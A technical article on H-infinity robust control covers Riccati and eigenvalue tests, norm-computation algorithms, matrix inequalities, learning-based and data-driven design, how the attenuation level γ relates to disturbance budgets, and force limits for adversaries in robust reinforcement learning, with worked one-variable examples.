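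The spectral radius condition does not always fail first. *H-Infinity Norm Calculation via a State Space Formulation* gives numerical results in which the Riccati conditions fail before it. A more accurate sensor can produce such a case. If a = −1 and the sensor reads y = 2x + v, the product PΣ is only 0.37 when γ reaches 0.707, well below γ² = 0.5. The first condition therefore fails before the spectral radius condition, and γ* is the same as with perfect measurement. A program that tested only the spectral radius would miss this failure.

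### The norm of a controller already chosen

A designer who already has a controller, perhaps one that a learning algorithm produced, needs its norm rather than γ*. This calculation also searches over γ, but the test is simpler. Let F = A − BK be the matrix of the closed loop and M = Q + KᵀRK the weights of its cost. The Hamiltonian matrix for the norm is

N = [ F, γ⁻²DDᵀ ; −M, −Fᵀ ].

If the loop is stable, its norm is below γ exactly when N has no eigenvalue on the imaginary axis, so the test needs no separate check on the sign of a Riccati solution. F and M already include the controller's gain, so only the disturbance can still vary.

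The eigenvalues provide this information because an imaginary number iω is an eigenvalue of N exactly when γ is one of the loop's amplification factors at the frequency ω. The largest amplification factor varies continuously with frequency and falls to zero at high frequencies, so it must equal γ at some frequency if γ is below its peak. Each such frequency gives an imaginary eigenvalue. When γ is above the peak, no amplification factor reaches it, and N has no imaginary eigenvalues.

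For a = −1 with the LQR gain of 0.414, the eigenvalues of N are ±√(2 − 1.17/γ²). They are imaginary at γ = 0.7 (±0.63i) and real at γ = 0.8 (±0.41), so the norm lies between 0.7 and 0.8. The norm with this gain is 0.765, while the search over all controllers ends at 0.707.

Boyd, Balakrishnan and Kabamba (1988) used this test in a bisection method in *On Computing the H_infinity-norm of a Transfer Matrix*. They reported that the method was far more efficient than a search over frequencies and computed the norm with guaranteed accuracy. A search over a grid of frequencies lacks that guarantee because it can miss a narrow peak between two grid points. The journal version is *A bisection method for computing the H∞ norm of a transfer matrix* (Kabamba, Boyd and Balakrishnan, 1989).

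Bisection uses only the yes-or-no answer and ignores where the crossings are. In 1990 Bruinsma and Steinbuch, and independently Boyd and Balakrishnan, published a faster method that uses the crossings as well. Benner and Mitchell (2017), in *Faster and more accurate computation of the H∞ norm via optimization*, call it the standard algorithm. It starts from the amplification at some frequency, which can't exceed the norm, and raises this lower bound in four steps:

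1. Set γ to the lower bound and compute the imaginary eigenvalues of N.
2. Sort the corresponding frequencies and find the intervals where the amplification curve lies above γ.
3. Compute the amplification at the midpoint of each interval.
4. Take the largest result as the new lower bound and repeat.

Consider a weight on a lightly damped spring, whose position x follows x″ + 0.2x′ + x = w, with x as the output. A constant force has an amplification of 1, so the search starts at γ = 1. The amplification equals 1 at the frequencies 0 and 1.4, and at their midpoint, 0.7, it is 1.89. The next two rounds give 4.77 and 5.0251. The exact norm is 5.0252, so three eigenvalue computations bring the error below 0.0001. Bisection on the bracket from 1 to 10 would need 17 computations to guarantee the same accuracy.

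The rapid improvement at the end is typical. The method converges quadratically near the solution, so each round roughly squares the relative error. A 1998 refinement replaces each midpoint with the peak of a cubic curve fitted to the height and slope at both ends of the interval. Benner and Mitchell report that this refinement cut eigenvalue computations from six to four in its one published example.

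Their own improvement computes eigenvalues less often. For a system with n states, each round requires the eigenvalues of a matrix with 2n rows, and the work grows with n³. Evaluating the amplification at a single frequency is much faster, by up to 119 times in their timings for systems with 400 states, 10 inputs and 10 outputs. They therefore run an ordinary optimization routine, such as Newton's method, from the best midpoint to the top of its peak, and compute eigenvalues again only to check whether a higher peak exists elsewhere.

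Sima (2023) describes a stopping rule that sets γ to (1 + ε) times the current lower bound, where ε is the tolerance. If N then has no imaginary eigenvalues, the norm is within a factor of 1 + ε of the bound, and the search ends. In discrete time, the program checks for eigenvalues on the unit circle instead of the imaginary axis.

Benner and Mitchell give MATLAB's default tolerance as 0.01. On their test problems, the resulting errors reached 0.7 percent, and near-full precision often took two to four times as long. An error of that size matters little in a final report on a controller, but when an algorithm adjusts a controller in small steps and compares the norms before and after, the tolerance alone may produce misleading jumps. Benner and Mitchell quote a comment from the source code of HIFOO, which works this way, describing the default as "too crude".

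### Matrix inequalities in place of a search

Wang and Tang (2026), in *Zeroth-Order Nonsmooth Nonconvex Optimization with Convex Liftings*, distinguish Riccati methods from two alternatives, linear matrix inequalities and direct search over the controller's parameters. A designer using linear matrix inequalities can minimize γ² in a single optimization, without bisection.

To see how, fix a gain k in the one-number system, so that x′ = (a − k)x + w. The norm is below γ if some positive number p satisfies

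2p(a − k)x² + 2pxw + (1 + k²)x² − γ²w² < 0

whenever x and w are not both zero. The left side is the rate of change of px² plus the running payoff. Its worst case is w = px/γ², which leaves the condition

2p(a − k) + 1 + k² + p²/γ² < 0.

The unknowns p and k multiply each other here, which makes the problem nonconvex. Setting φ = γ²/p and l = kφ, and multiplying the condition by γ²/p², removes the product:

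2aφ − 2l + 1 + (φ² + l²)/γ² < 0.

This inequality holds exactly when the matrix

[ 2aφ − 2l + 1, φ, l ; φ, −γ², 0 ; l, 0, −γ² ]

is negative definite. Every entry is linear in φ, l and γ², so the permitted values form a convex set. A standard solver for semidefinite programs, which optimize a linear objective under constraints of this kind, can then minimize γ² directly. The gain is k = l/φ or, for a system with many states, K = LΦ⁻¹.

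For a = −1, the minimum is γ² = ½, at φ = l = ½, which gives a gain of k = l/φ = 1. For a = +1, the unstable system, γ² approaches 1 as l approaches 1 and φ approaches 0, so the gain grows without limit. In the solver's output, this growth appears as a φ near zero or, in the matrix case, a nearly singular Φ.

Megretski proves, under a mild technical condition, that a Riccati equation of this type has a stabilizing, positive semidefinite solution exactly when the corresponding strict inequality has a positive definite solution. The Riccati test and the matrix inequality test therefore accept the same values of γ. The matrix inequality takes more computation for large systems, since with 100 states the symmetric matrix Φ alone has 5,050 unknown entries.

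### Numerical trouble near γ*, and why designers back off

The tests become unreliable when γ is close to γ*. For a = −1, the game's Hamiltonian matrix has eigenvalues ±√(2 − 1/γ²), which meet at zero when γ = γ*. Near that point, the square root magnifies rounding errors. An error of 10⁻¹⁶ in the matrix can move the eigenvalues by about 10⁻⁸, which hides whether eigenvalues that small lie on the imaginary axis or beside it. Benner and Mitchell warn of the same problem in norm computation, where rounding errors easily push imaginary eigenvalues off the axis and the standard algorithm can then return a wrong norm. As a remedy, they cite an eigenvalue solver that preserves the symmetry of Hamiltonian matrices but works with a larger matrix.

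With noisy measurements, the controller's formulas also deteriorate as γ approaches γ*. In Doyle and colleagues' controller, the state estimator's gain includes the factor (I − γ⁻²ΣP)⁻¹, which ceases to exist when the third condition fails. For a = −1 and y = x + v, where γ* is 0.732, the estimator's gain is 0.67 at γ = 1, 1.4 at γ = 0.8, 7.8 at γ = 0.74 and 60 at γ = 0.733. As the gain rises, the estimator responds faster, and in the limit the controller reduces to u = −0.73y, which passes sensor noise of every frequency straight to the actuator. Doyle and colleagues mention a rearranged form of the equations that avoids the inverse and usually remains valid at γ*, but it gives the same controller.

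Megretski gives a general reason for this behaviour. An optimal H-infinity loop has the same largest amplification at every frequency, so its response does not die away at high frequencies. He illustrates this with an estimation problem in which the error responds to the disturbance according to

T(s) = K(s)(1 − s)/(1 + s) − 1/(s + 1),

where s is the complex frequency and K is the filter to be designed. At s = 1 the first term vanishes for any stable K, so |T(1)| = ½ and the norm cannot be below ½. The constant filter K = ½ attains this bound, and T then equals −½ at all frequencies. With K = 0 the amplification is 1 for slow disturbances but falls toward zero for fast ones. K = 0 is also the best filter on average against white noise, which contains all frequencies equally. The optimal H-infinity filter halves the worst case but lets through half of every fast disturbance.

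There may also be more than one optimal controller when the system has several control inputs or sensors. Megretski duplicates the estimation problem with the second copy at half the scale. The first copy alone fixes the norm at ½, so the second filter can be any constant from 0 to ½ without changing the norm. An H-infinity optimal controller may therefore handle part of the system poorly. Designing for a γ slightly above γ* weakens the guarantee only a little and avoids most of these problems. In the example with a noisy sensor, γ = 0.8 is 9 percent above γ*, and the estimator's gain is 1.4 instead of 60.

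### Policy gradients at a fixed γ

Policy-gradient methods can also work with a γ that the designer has fixed in advance. In the formulation of Zhang and colleagues, the learner minimizes an upper bound on the average cost under random noise instead of searching for γ*. It does so under two constraints: the gain K must stabilize the system, and the norm of the loop must stay below γ. When both hold, a Riccati equation for that K has a suitable solution P_K, from which the learner computes the cost and its gradient.

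The designer therefore has to supply a γ above γ* and a starting gain that already satisfies both constraints. For the one-number drone at γ² = 3, gains from 0.71 to 1.13 satisfy them. The LQR gain would be the natural starting point, but at 0.62 it is too low. At a gain of k = ½, the Riccati equation has no real solution, so there is no gradient to follow.

From a permitted start the Gauss–Newton method, one of the two that keep the norm below γ, converges quickly. In the one-number drone a full step works as follows:

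1. Solve for P under the current gain k.
2. Compute P̃ = P/(1 − P/γ²), which is P adjusted for the worst disturbance.
3. Set the new gain to P̃/(1 + P̃).

With γ² = 3 and a starting gain of k = 0.75, the first step gives P = 1.875, P̃ = 5 and a new gain of 0.833. The second step gives 0.823, which agrees with the optimal gain to three decimals.

These calculations use the exact model. A learner that estimates the gradient from trial runs makes sampling errors, which can push a gain very close to the edge of the permitted range outside it. *Derivative-Free Policy Optimization for Linear Risk-Sensitive and Robust Control Design* notes that the earlier proof allows gains to come arbitrarily close to the edge. For games of finite length, it proves that the gains can stay at least a fixed distance from the edge, and uses this to derive the first bounds on how many sampled runs such a method needs.

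Wang and Tang minimize the H-infinity norm directly, so the designer does not have to choose γ first. Their algorithm uses only values of the norm at chosen gains, without derivatives or a model. At each stage, it adds a quadratic penalty for moving away from the current gain, which makes that stage's problem strongly convex. It solves the problem approximately, using step sizes that keep the system stable at every gain it tries, with high probability.

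With high probability, the algorithm comes within ε of the smallest possible norm after a number of evaluations that grows roughly as n_u n_x/ε³, where n_u and n_x are the numbers of control inputs and states. Halving the error multiplies the bound on the evaluations by about eight, while bisection with a known model needs only one more test. The bound assumes the norm at each gain is known. On a physical system without a model, measuring that norm would require finding the worst disturbance by experiment.

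These guarantees cover only controllers that measure the whole state. *Policy Optimization of Mixed H2/H-infinity Control (2026)* reports that researchers have proved convergence to the global optimum for state feedback. For a fixed gain acting on partial measurements, they have proved convergence only to Goldstein stationary points, where small changes in the gain are no longer guaranteed to bring an improvement. A learner may stop at such a point with a norm well above γ*, so its final norm is only an upper bound on γ*.

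### When the model is unknown

Other methods design the controller directly from recorded states and controls. The recordings are noisy, so many systems could have produced the same data, and these methods look for one controller that works for all of them.

*Operator-based data embedding for data-driven control of continuous-time systems from noisy data (2026)* gives a test of this kind at a fixed γ. It uses a matrix inequality in three unknowns, Φ, L and a positive number α. If the inequality has a solution, the gain K = LΦ⁻¹ stabilizes every system consistent with the data and keeps each system's norm below γ. If it has no solution, no single gain has a guarantee of this form for all of those systems. Because the test gives a yes or no at each γ, it can replace the Riccati test in a bisection.

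*Data-Driven Structured Controller Design Using the Matrix S-Procedure (2025)* minimizes γ from the data instead, and proves that a longer recording never makes the result worse. The paper calls this result γ*, but it is a bound certified from the data, and the true system's optimal attenuation level may be lower because of uncertainty about the system. In an example with an unstable discrete-time system, *Dynamic Output-Feedback Controller Synthesis for Dissipativity and H2 Performance (2025)* finds that design from noise-free data achieves the same performance as design from the exact model.

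With noisy data, the designer must also state in advance how large the noise can be. The 2025 paper on structured controllers limits the noise at each instant. *A New Noise Model for Data-driven Control (2026)* instead bounds a generalized Frobenius norm, which measures the size of the whole noise record. A looser bound makes the guarantee cover more systems, so it can raise the certified γ but never lower it. If the bound is too tight, the guarantee may not cover the true system.

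## Translating gamma into a disturbance budget

A designer may have a fair idea of how much disturbance to expect but not of how heavily to penalize it. Weather records, for instance, can suggest a disturbance budget, either as total energy for one flight or as average power, which is energy per time step. γ² is the Lagrange multiplier on this budget, the penalty per unit of energy at which the worst-case disturbance uses exactly the budgeted amount.

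### The price that matches a budget

Suppose a drone is 3 units from its mark when a single push w arrives, and the damage is the squared offset afterwards, (3 + w)². If the budget caps the push's energy, w², at 1, the worst push is w = 1 and the damage is 16. Replacing the cap with a penalty of γ² per unit of energy gives the payoff (3 + w)² − γ²w². This peaks at w = 3/(γ² − 1), which is ⅓ at γ² = 10, 2 at γ² = 2.5 and 1 at γ² = 4. A budget of 1 therefore corresponds to γ² = 4.

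The penalty weight on the disturbance, here 4, is also the rate at which the worst-case damage grows with the budget. Raising the budget from 1 to 1.1 raises the damage from 16 to 16.39, an increase close to 4 × 0.1 = 0.4.

For a whole flight under a fixed controller, with a total energy budget E, the argument has three steps.

1. A disturbance within the budget leaves E − ‖w‖² at zero or above. Its cost J is therefore at most J − γ²‖w‖² + γ²E.
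2. The worst cost under the budget is therefore at most the highest payoff in the priced game plus γ²E, whatever γ the designer picks.
3. If the best disturbance in the priced game happens to use exactly E, the bound in step 2 is exact.

Step 2 always holds and is called weak duality. Strong duality means that some γ makes the bound exact, as in the example, where the payoff of 12 plus 4 × 1 gives 16. The designer then searches for the controller and γ that together minimize the bound.

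### From rest and without noise, the budget drops out

If the drone is on its mark when the push w arrives, the damage is w² and the adversary's payoff is (1 − γ²)w². The adversary therefore does best with no push when γ is above 1, and with an arbitrarily large one when γ is below 1. When γ is exactly 1, every push has a payoff of zero, so γ no longer determines the size of the disturbance.

The same happens over a whole flight from rest. The worst-case cost under a linear controller is E times the square of the loop's H-infinity norm, so the controller with the lowest norm is best for any budget E. For the one-number drone, xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + uₜ + wₜ with unit weights, that controller has gain k = 1 and a worst-case cost of 2E, and the matching multiplier is γ*² = 2 at every budget. Rawlings and Mannini (2025) derive the one-step version in *Optimal feedback solutions to the disturbance attenuation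 regulator*, where the multiplier at zero offset is the same for all positive budgets.

Changing the disturbance budget changes γ only if something else affects the system, such as an initial offset or background noise.

### Starting away from the target

When the drone is off target by y, a push of w adds 2yw + w² to the squared offset. The first term grows with the square root of the push's energy, so the first units of energy add the most. For a single push with energy budget E, the matching penalty per unit of energy is γ² = 1 + |y|/√E, which falls toward 1 as the budget grows.

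Mannini, Strässer and Rawlings, in *Optimal Design of Disturbance Attenuation Feedback Controllers for Linear Dynamical Systems*, reduce the game with a total energy budget to a search over one number, the multiplier. Mannini and Rawlings (2026), in *Disturbance Attenuation Regulator I-B*, extend the approach to endless games. Apart from constant factors, the designer minimizes

x₀ᵀPx₀ + γ²E

over all γ that keep the game finite. P solves the game's Riccati equation at that γ, so the first term is the value of the priced game.

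In the one-number drone example, the disturbance's total energy rises as the penalty on it, γ², falls toward 2, but from an offset x₀ it never exceeds x₀²/3. If the budget is larger than that, no penalty above 2 uses it up, so the optimal γ stays at γ* and the controller is the H-infinity controller. A smaller budget corresponds to a larger γ and a gain closer to that of the ordinary regulator, LQR.

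| Initial offset divided by √E | γ² | Initial gain |
|---|---|---|
| up to 1.73 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 3.25 | 3 | 0.82 |
| 5.06 | 4.2 | 0.75 |
| 13.7 | 10 | 0.67 |
| no disturbance (E = 0) | ∞ | 0.62 |

When the system has many state variables, the H-infinity gain is optimal inside an ellipsoid around the target, as Mannini and Rawlings show for games of finite length. Outside the ellipsoid, the optimal gain depends on the state, so the optimal controller can be nonlinear.

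The gain also depends on how much of the disturbance budget has been used, and calm steps make this controller more cautious by raising the gain. If the drone starts at 13.7 with E = 1 and the first step is calm, the gain of 0.67 reduces the offset to 4.6. The whole budget remains, so the optimal gain rises to 0.76. After a second calm step, the offset is about 1.1 and the gain is 1. If the wind instead follows its worst-case rule, the offset and the square root of the remaining budget both shrink by a factor of 0.4 per step, so the gain stays at 0.67.

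Solving this game directly would require a value for every combination of state and remaining budget, which is impractical with many states. With the multiplier, the controller solves a convex problem in one variable at each step. In a test by Mannini and Rawlings, a step took about ten seconds for a system with 300 states, 300 controls and 300 disturbances.

Some systems have no such ellipsoid in an endless game. Mannini and Rawlings call these systems degenerate and give the example xₜ₊₁ = 0.5xₜ + uₜ + wₜ with Q = 0.2 and R = 1, where γ*² is 0.444. As γ falls toward γ*, the worst disturbance cancels the loop's decay, as it did for the stable continuous-time system. The budget it uses from any nonzero offset therefore grows without limit, and every finite budget corresponds to a γ strictly above γ*. In games of finite length, the region around the target still exists, but it shrinks as the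 game gets longer.

The extra protection is often unnecessary. Rawlings and Mannini simulated a car suspension and a chemical reactor under disturbances such as bumps, steps and ramps. LQR did better than the budget-based controller in about 70 percent of cases on both systems.

### Background noise and average power

In an endless flight, the effect of the initial offset dies out, but random noise keeps pushing the drone off its mark. Lee and colleagues therefore study the system

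xₜ₊₁ = Axₜ + Buₜ + nₜ + δₜ,

where n is random noise with covariance Σ and δ is the adversary's push. The adversary observes the noise up to and including the current step, and its average power may not exceed ε.

At a fixed price, both players keep their rules from the game without noise, except that the adversary also responds to the current noise:

δₜ = Δ(A_K xₜ + nₜ), with Δ = (γ²I − P)⁻¹P and A_K = A − BK.

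The adversary enlarges the offset that the controller and the noise would otherwise leave. Lee and colleagues use bisection to find the γ at which the adversary's average power equals ε, starting between γ* and a γ where the adversary uses less power than ε. At each midpoint they compute K and Δ, and then the average power this adversary uses against this controller. If the power is below ε, the search continues at lower γ. Otherwise it continues at higher γ. The final K is optimal for the budget, and its worst average cost per step is trace(MΣ) + γ²ε, where M = P + P(γ²I − P)⁻¹P.

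For the one-number drone with noise of variance 1, the power has a short formula. Let y = A_K x + n be the offset that would follow without the adversary. The adversary multiplies it by 1 + Δ, so one step later y has become A_K(1 + Δ)y plus new noise. Its variance settles at 1/(1 − (A_K(1 + Δ))²), and multiplying by Δ² gives the power:

ε = Δ²/(1 − (A_K(1 + Δ))²).

At γ² = 10, for example, P is 5/3, the gain is ⅔, A_K is ⅓ and Δ is 0.2, so ε = 0.04/(1 − 0.16) ≈ 0.048. The table gives the results of the same calculation at other values of γ. Lee and colleagues note that their algorithm can also evaluate a controller chosen in advance, and the last column gives the results of doing this for LQR. All costs are averages per step.

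| γ | ε | Gain | Cost with noise alone | Worst cost at ε | Worst cost of LQR at ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ∞ | 0 | 0.62 | 1.62 | 1.62 | 1.62 |
| 3.16 | 0.05 | 0.67 | 1.63 | 2.48 | 2.49 |
| 2.05 | 0.63 | 0.75 | 1.67 | 5.63 | 5.89 |
| 1.70 | 3.8 | 0.83 | 1.74 | 16.0 | 18.6 |
| 1.54 | 23 | 0.91 | 1.84 | 64.7 | 89.4 |

The search for the ε = 1 controller can start from the bracket 1.414 to 3.16. At the midpoint, 2.29, the adversary uses a power of 0.29, so the upper end moves down. At the next midpoint, 1.85, it uses 1.48, so the lower end moves up. The search ends at γ ≈ 1.93, with a gain of 0.77.

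For this drone, the relation γ² ≈ 2 + √(3/ε) is accurate to about 1 percent at every budget. Any finite ε therefore gives a γ above γ* = √2, and quadrupling the budget halves the distance between γ² and 2. γ approaches the breakdown value γ* only as the budget grows without limit. Setting a finite average power in this linear problem therefore avoids the values of γ at which no controller works, which a designer could choose by setting γ directly. A budget that is far too large instead produces a very high worst-case cost. This protection requires a controller that can push as hard as it needs to, because even an adversary with limited force can defeat a controller whose own force is limited.

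The power can grow without limit in two ways. For the drone, Δ goes to infinity as γ falls to γ*, while A_K(1 + Δ) approaches only ½. If the degenerate system above is subject to noise, Δ stops at 9, but A_K(1 + Δ) rises to 1, so the adversary's pushes accumulate without decaying.

γ depends only on the ratio ε/σ², where σ² is the noise variance, because the same adversary rule uses σ² times as much power as it would with unit-variance noise. Lee and colleagues point out that the controller for a fixed ε therefore depends on the noise statistics, unlike the LQR controller. If ε stays fixed while the noise fades, γ falls to γ* and the budget again has no effect on it.

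Lee and colleagues tested the method on a linearized model of a Boeing 747 with ε = 0.5 and noise of variance 1 in each state. The ordinary regulator had the lowest cost under noise alone, with the new controller close behind. The new controller did best against the worst-case adversary with ε = 0.5, and also under noise with a slowly varying mean, a disturbance it was not designed for. In a second experiment, on a simple two-state system, the same range of budgets reduced nominal performance more when the system was harder to control, which is consistent with their bounds.

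### A separate limit at every step

A force limit caps each push separately, so each step needs its own penalty per unit of energy. Suppose the one-number drone starts on its mark and receives two pushes, each with an energy of at most 1, and the cost includes the final squared offset. The first push moves the drone by 1, the controller cancels the offset, and the second push moves it by 1 again. The total cost is 3, with 1 each for the first offset, the correction, and the final offset. The matching penalties are 2 for the first push and 1 for the second, because the controller has to respond to the first push but the game ends after the second.

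If the disturbance instead has a total energy of 2 that can be split freely between the two steps, the worst cost rises to 3.41. The worst split puts 1.71 on the first push and 0.29 on the second, and the same penalty of 1.71 per unit of energy applies to both. Energy shifts toward the more damaging step until a small addition would raise the cost equally at either step. Separate limits prevent this shift, so the penalties can differ.

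Mannini and Rawlings solve the general problem with N steps and an energy limit Eₜ at each. Apart from constant factors, they minimize

x₀ᵀP₀x₀ + Σₜ γₜ²Eₜ

over N prices γₜ². The discrete-time condition on γ now applies to each price separately, so in the one-number case γₜ² must be at least the value of P at the following step. The problem is convex. The controller solves it again at every step from the measured state, with one price fewer each time. It does not need to know what the disturbance has spent, because an unused allowance does not carry over.

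The two forms of limit lead to different behaviour after a large initial offset. Mannini and Rawlings compare them on the drone with Q = 0.2, where P is 0.55 for LQR and 1.2 for H-infinity control. One limit allows an energy of 1 per step, and the other allows the same total over the whole game. Under the total budget, a large initial offset moves P toward a level between the two values, which depends on the offset. Under the per-step limit, P starts between the two values but soon approaches 1.2 and stays close to it for most of the game, because the controller has by then removed the offset and the disturbance still receives a new allowance at every step.

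For an infinite-horizon game with the same disturbance bound at every step, this suggests a disturbance penalty of γ*² and the H-infinity controller. Mannini and Rawlings obtain this result by taking a formal limit and say that it has not yet been rigorously proved.

### Where price and budget stop matching

The matching multiplier depends on who moves first. In the earlier single-move example, with cost (u + w)² + u² and |w| ≤ 1, the worst cost and the matching multiplier are both 1 if the controller moves first and both ½ if the disturbance does. At a multiplier of 0.75, the disturbance's payoff is unlimited if the controller moves first and zero if the disturbance does. Mannini and colleagues show that the multiplier has a different lower bound in each order of play, so a designer who computes it for the wrong order can set it below the critical value.

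Replacing the penalty on the disturbance with a cap can also keep alternating play from converging. In the same example, the controller's best reply to w = 1 is u = −½. The disturbance then switches to w = −1, the controller to u = ½, and the cycle repeats. The controller's optimal choice, u = 0, is not a best reply to either disturbance. Rawlings and Mannini quote Witsenhausen's 1968 warning that "a global minimax need not be a local minimax." With a penalty weight of 3 and no cap, the best replies are w = u/2 and u = −w/2, so u and w both converge to zero.

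The power limit in Lee and colleagues' problem applies to each realized noise sequence, so the γ that matches the limit varies with the noise. They therefore need a separate proof that a single fixed γ is enough in an infinite-horizon game.

When each push has its own limit, the bound computed from penalty weights can stay above the true worst-case damage, whatever weights are chosen. Suppose the damage under a fixed controller is the sum of the squared differences between three pushes, each of size at most 1. The most damaging choice sets two pushes to 1 and one to −1, which gives 8. The lowest bound that penalty weights can give is 9, with a weight of 3 on each push. Damage of 9 would require three pushes of size 1 that add up to zero, which is impossible. The one-number drone has no such gap, because a full-strength push away from the target is always the worst. With several states, the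 match between the bound and the worst case depends on the proof in Mannini and Rawlings' preprint, which assumes that the control can act in every direction in which the disturbance acts.

In a nonlinear system, even a single energy budget can have no corresponding penalty. Suppose a gust causes damage of 2 per unit of energy, plus 100 if its energy reaches 4, which is enough to push the drone into a wall. If the penalty per unit of energy is between 2 and 27, the adversary's best gust has energy of exactly 4, and above 27 it has none. No penalty produces a gust with energy 1, 2 or 3, so a designer who wants an adversary of that strength has to impose the budget directly.

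## Fixed force limits for a learned adversary, and tasks made unsolvable

When a neural network plays the adversary, designers usually cap what it may do at each time step instead of penalizing its effort. Pinto, Davidson and colleagues introduced the best-known such method in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2017). They took from H-infinity control the idea that a modelling error acts on a system like an extra force. If a simulator underestimates friction, for example, the real robot meets an additional force against its motion. An agent that withstands well-aimed forces should cope with the wrong friction or mass, without the designer having to list every parameter that might be wrong.

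### Training two agents in turn

The method alternates between the two agents:

1. Start with random policies for the protagonist and the adversary.
2. Hold the adversary's policy fixed, run episodes in which both agents act, and improve the protagonist's policy for a set number of updates.
3. Hold the protagonist's policy fixed and improve the adversary's in the same way.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3.

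The adversary keeps learning because a protagonist that always faced the same one might learn to counter only that adversary's behavior. Both agents learn with trust region policy optimization (TRPO), a policy-gradient method that limits how much each update changes the policy. Pinto and colleagues compared this approach with TRPO without an adversary on five simulated tasks. The table shows where the adversary could push and the average return of each method's best policy when tested without an adversary.

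| Task | Where the adversary pushes | TRPO alone | With adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| InvertedPendulum (a pole on a cart) | Centre of the pole | 1000 | 1000 |
| HalfCheetah (a two-legged runner) | Torso and both feet | 5093 | 5444 |
| Swimmer (three links in a fluid) | Centre of the body | 358 | 354 |
| Hopper (one leg) | Foot | 3614 | 3590 |
| Walker2d (two legs) | Both feet | 5418 | 5854 |

The best policies gained 7 to 8 percent on two tasks and lost about 1 percent on two others. But across 50 training runs per task with different random seeds, the adversarially trained agents had the higher mean return on all four locomotion tasks. They were also more robust to changes in the robots' mass or the friction after training.

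The maximum force the adversary can apply sets its strength, and a maximum of zero gives ordinary reinforcement learning. Pinto and colleagues warn that very large forces make learning unstable and that an unreasonably strong adversary can always prevent the protagonist from achieving the task. They give neither the limits they used nor a rule for choosing them. Force size is an incomplete measure of strength, because the adversary can push at points that the protagonist's motors don't control directly, such as a foot, and a force that is harmless at one point may be decisive at another.

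### What an agent with limited force can hold

The linear controllers of the earlier sections could push as hard as they needed to, which is why no finite energy budget could defeat them. A robot's motors have a maximum force. Take the unstable system from before,

x′ = x + u + w,

but limit the agent's push u to at most 1 in size and the wind w to at most ρ. When x is positive, the agent can do no better than u = −1 and the wind can do no worse than w = ρ. The offset then changes at the rate

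x′ = x − (1 − ρ).

The offset shrinks when |x| is below 1 − ρ and grows exponentially when |x| is above it, so the agent can bring the state back only in the first case.

With ρ = 0.6, the limit on the offset is 0.4. From an offset of 0.3, the agent returns to the target in 1.4 time units. From 0.5, the offset reaches 1 after 1.8 time units, even at the agent's full push. Beyond 1, the system's drift exceeds the agent's strongest push, so the agent can't recover even if the wind stops. At ρ = 1, the wind cancels the agent's full push, so every offset grows and the agent can't hold any state. A linear controller without a force limit would keep the offset bounded in the same wind. With a gain of 3, for example, the offset would settle at 0.5, where the controller pushes with a force of 1.5.

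A wind with a finite energy budget but no force limit can also defeat the limited agent. Suppose the system is at rest on its target when the wind starts blowing with strength 2e^(−t). Even if the agent pushes back with full force, the offset follows 1 − e^(−t) and approaches 1, the point of no return, while the wind uses a total energy of 2. Any budget above 2 is enough to push the state past that point. A wind with a force limit below 1 can't do this from the target, however much energy it uses.

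For nonlinear systems, Hamilton–Jacobi reachability computes the corresponding set numerically, by finding the states on a grid from which one player can succeed whatever the other does within its bounds. *Learning Robust Policies via Interpretable Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Guided Disturbances* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses this method to generate the adversary's actions during training. In one of its tasks, a defender with speed 1.5 has to catch an attacker with speed 1 before the attacker reaches its destination. The starting positions determine who wins under best play, so from some of them the defender cannot beat an optimal attacker however well it trains.

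The computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables, and current tools handle at most six. Hu and colleagues therefore used only part of the state to compute the disturbance for a simulated quadrotor, which has twelve state variables. They capped the disturbance at a physically feasible level of the same order of magnitude as the agent's control. That rule is too coarse for the one-number system, because ρ = 0.5 and ρ = 1 both satisfy it, yet ρ = 0.5 leaves half of the original range and ρ = 1 leaves none.

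### Letting the adversary into the agent's actions

Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, have the adversary interfere with the agent's own actions, and a single number α between 0 and 1 sets its strength. In the probabilistic version, the adversary's action replaces the agent's with probability α at each step, like a sudden shove. In the noisy version, the system always carries out the blend

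(1 − α)a + αā,

where a is the agent's action and ā the adversary's. They compare this to a steady interfering force, such as the effect of a robot being heavier than expected. When α is zero, both versions reduce to ordinary reinforcement learning.

Suppose both players' actions in the one-number system lie between −1 and 1. Under blending, the agent can push with a force of at most 1 − α and the adversary with at most α, so the agent can hold offsets below 1 − 2α. This limit is 0.8 at α = 0.1 and 0 at α = ½.

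Random replacement gives no such guarantee. If the adversary happens to control every step for 0.69 time units, it can push the state from the target to an offset of 1. In an endless task, such a run eventually occurs at any α above zero. It is very unlikely in a short episode with a small α, so the adversary's strength also depends on episode length.

Tessler and colleagues chose α by trial on a single task, Hopper. They tried 0.01, 0.05, 0.1, 0.15 and 0.2, trained each configuration with five random seeds, and tested the policies without an adversary on robot masses not seen in training. The probabilistic version did best with α between 0.1 and 0.15 and worse on either side. They chose 0.1, the more cautious end of that range, because a larger α gives the adversary more control. The noisy version showed no clear pattern, and small changes in its settings could alter the results radically.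 They used 0.1 for that version as well.

These settings also worked on most of the other tasks, where both versions generally beat the non-robust baseline even without disturbances. But on InvertedPendulum, the probabilistic version did worse than the baseline. Tessler and colleagues offer two explanations: settings tuned on Hopper may not suit other tasks, and an adversary with too large an α may prevent the agent from balancing the pole at all.

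The number of training updates also affects the adversary's strength. In the main experiments with the probabilistic version, the agent made ten updates for every one the adversary made. When Tessler and colleagues let the adversary update more often than the agent, performance fell, although in theory the order should not matter for this version. They note that the agent also received fewer updates in that test, so the stronger adversary may not be the only cause.

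In a less favourable later comparison, *Wasserstein Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2019) found the probabilistic version lacking in robustness. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (Nie, Fu and colleagues, 2025) instead adds a perturbation to the agent's action and caps each component at a radius ε. It does not train a separate adversary. A second value estimate predicts the agent's return if the worst permitted perturbation occurs at every step, and a short gradient search finds that perturbation.

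With actions scaled between −1 and 1, they tuned the radius for each task, using 0.15 for Ant (a four-legged robot), 0.2 for Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah and BipedalWalker, and 0.3 for LunarLander. On Walker2d, they also trained agents with different radii and tested them all at 0.2. Training radii between 0.20 and 0.25 gave the best robustness. The lower end did better against weak attacks such as random noise, and larger radii did better against strong ones. A designer who knows what radius to expect can start from that value and go slightly above it if the disturbances are likely to be well aimed.

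### Three results of excessive strength

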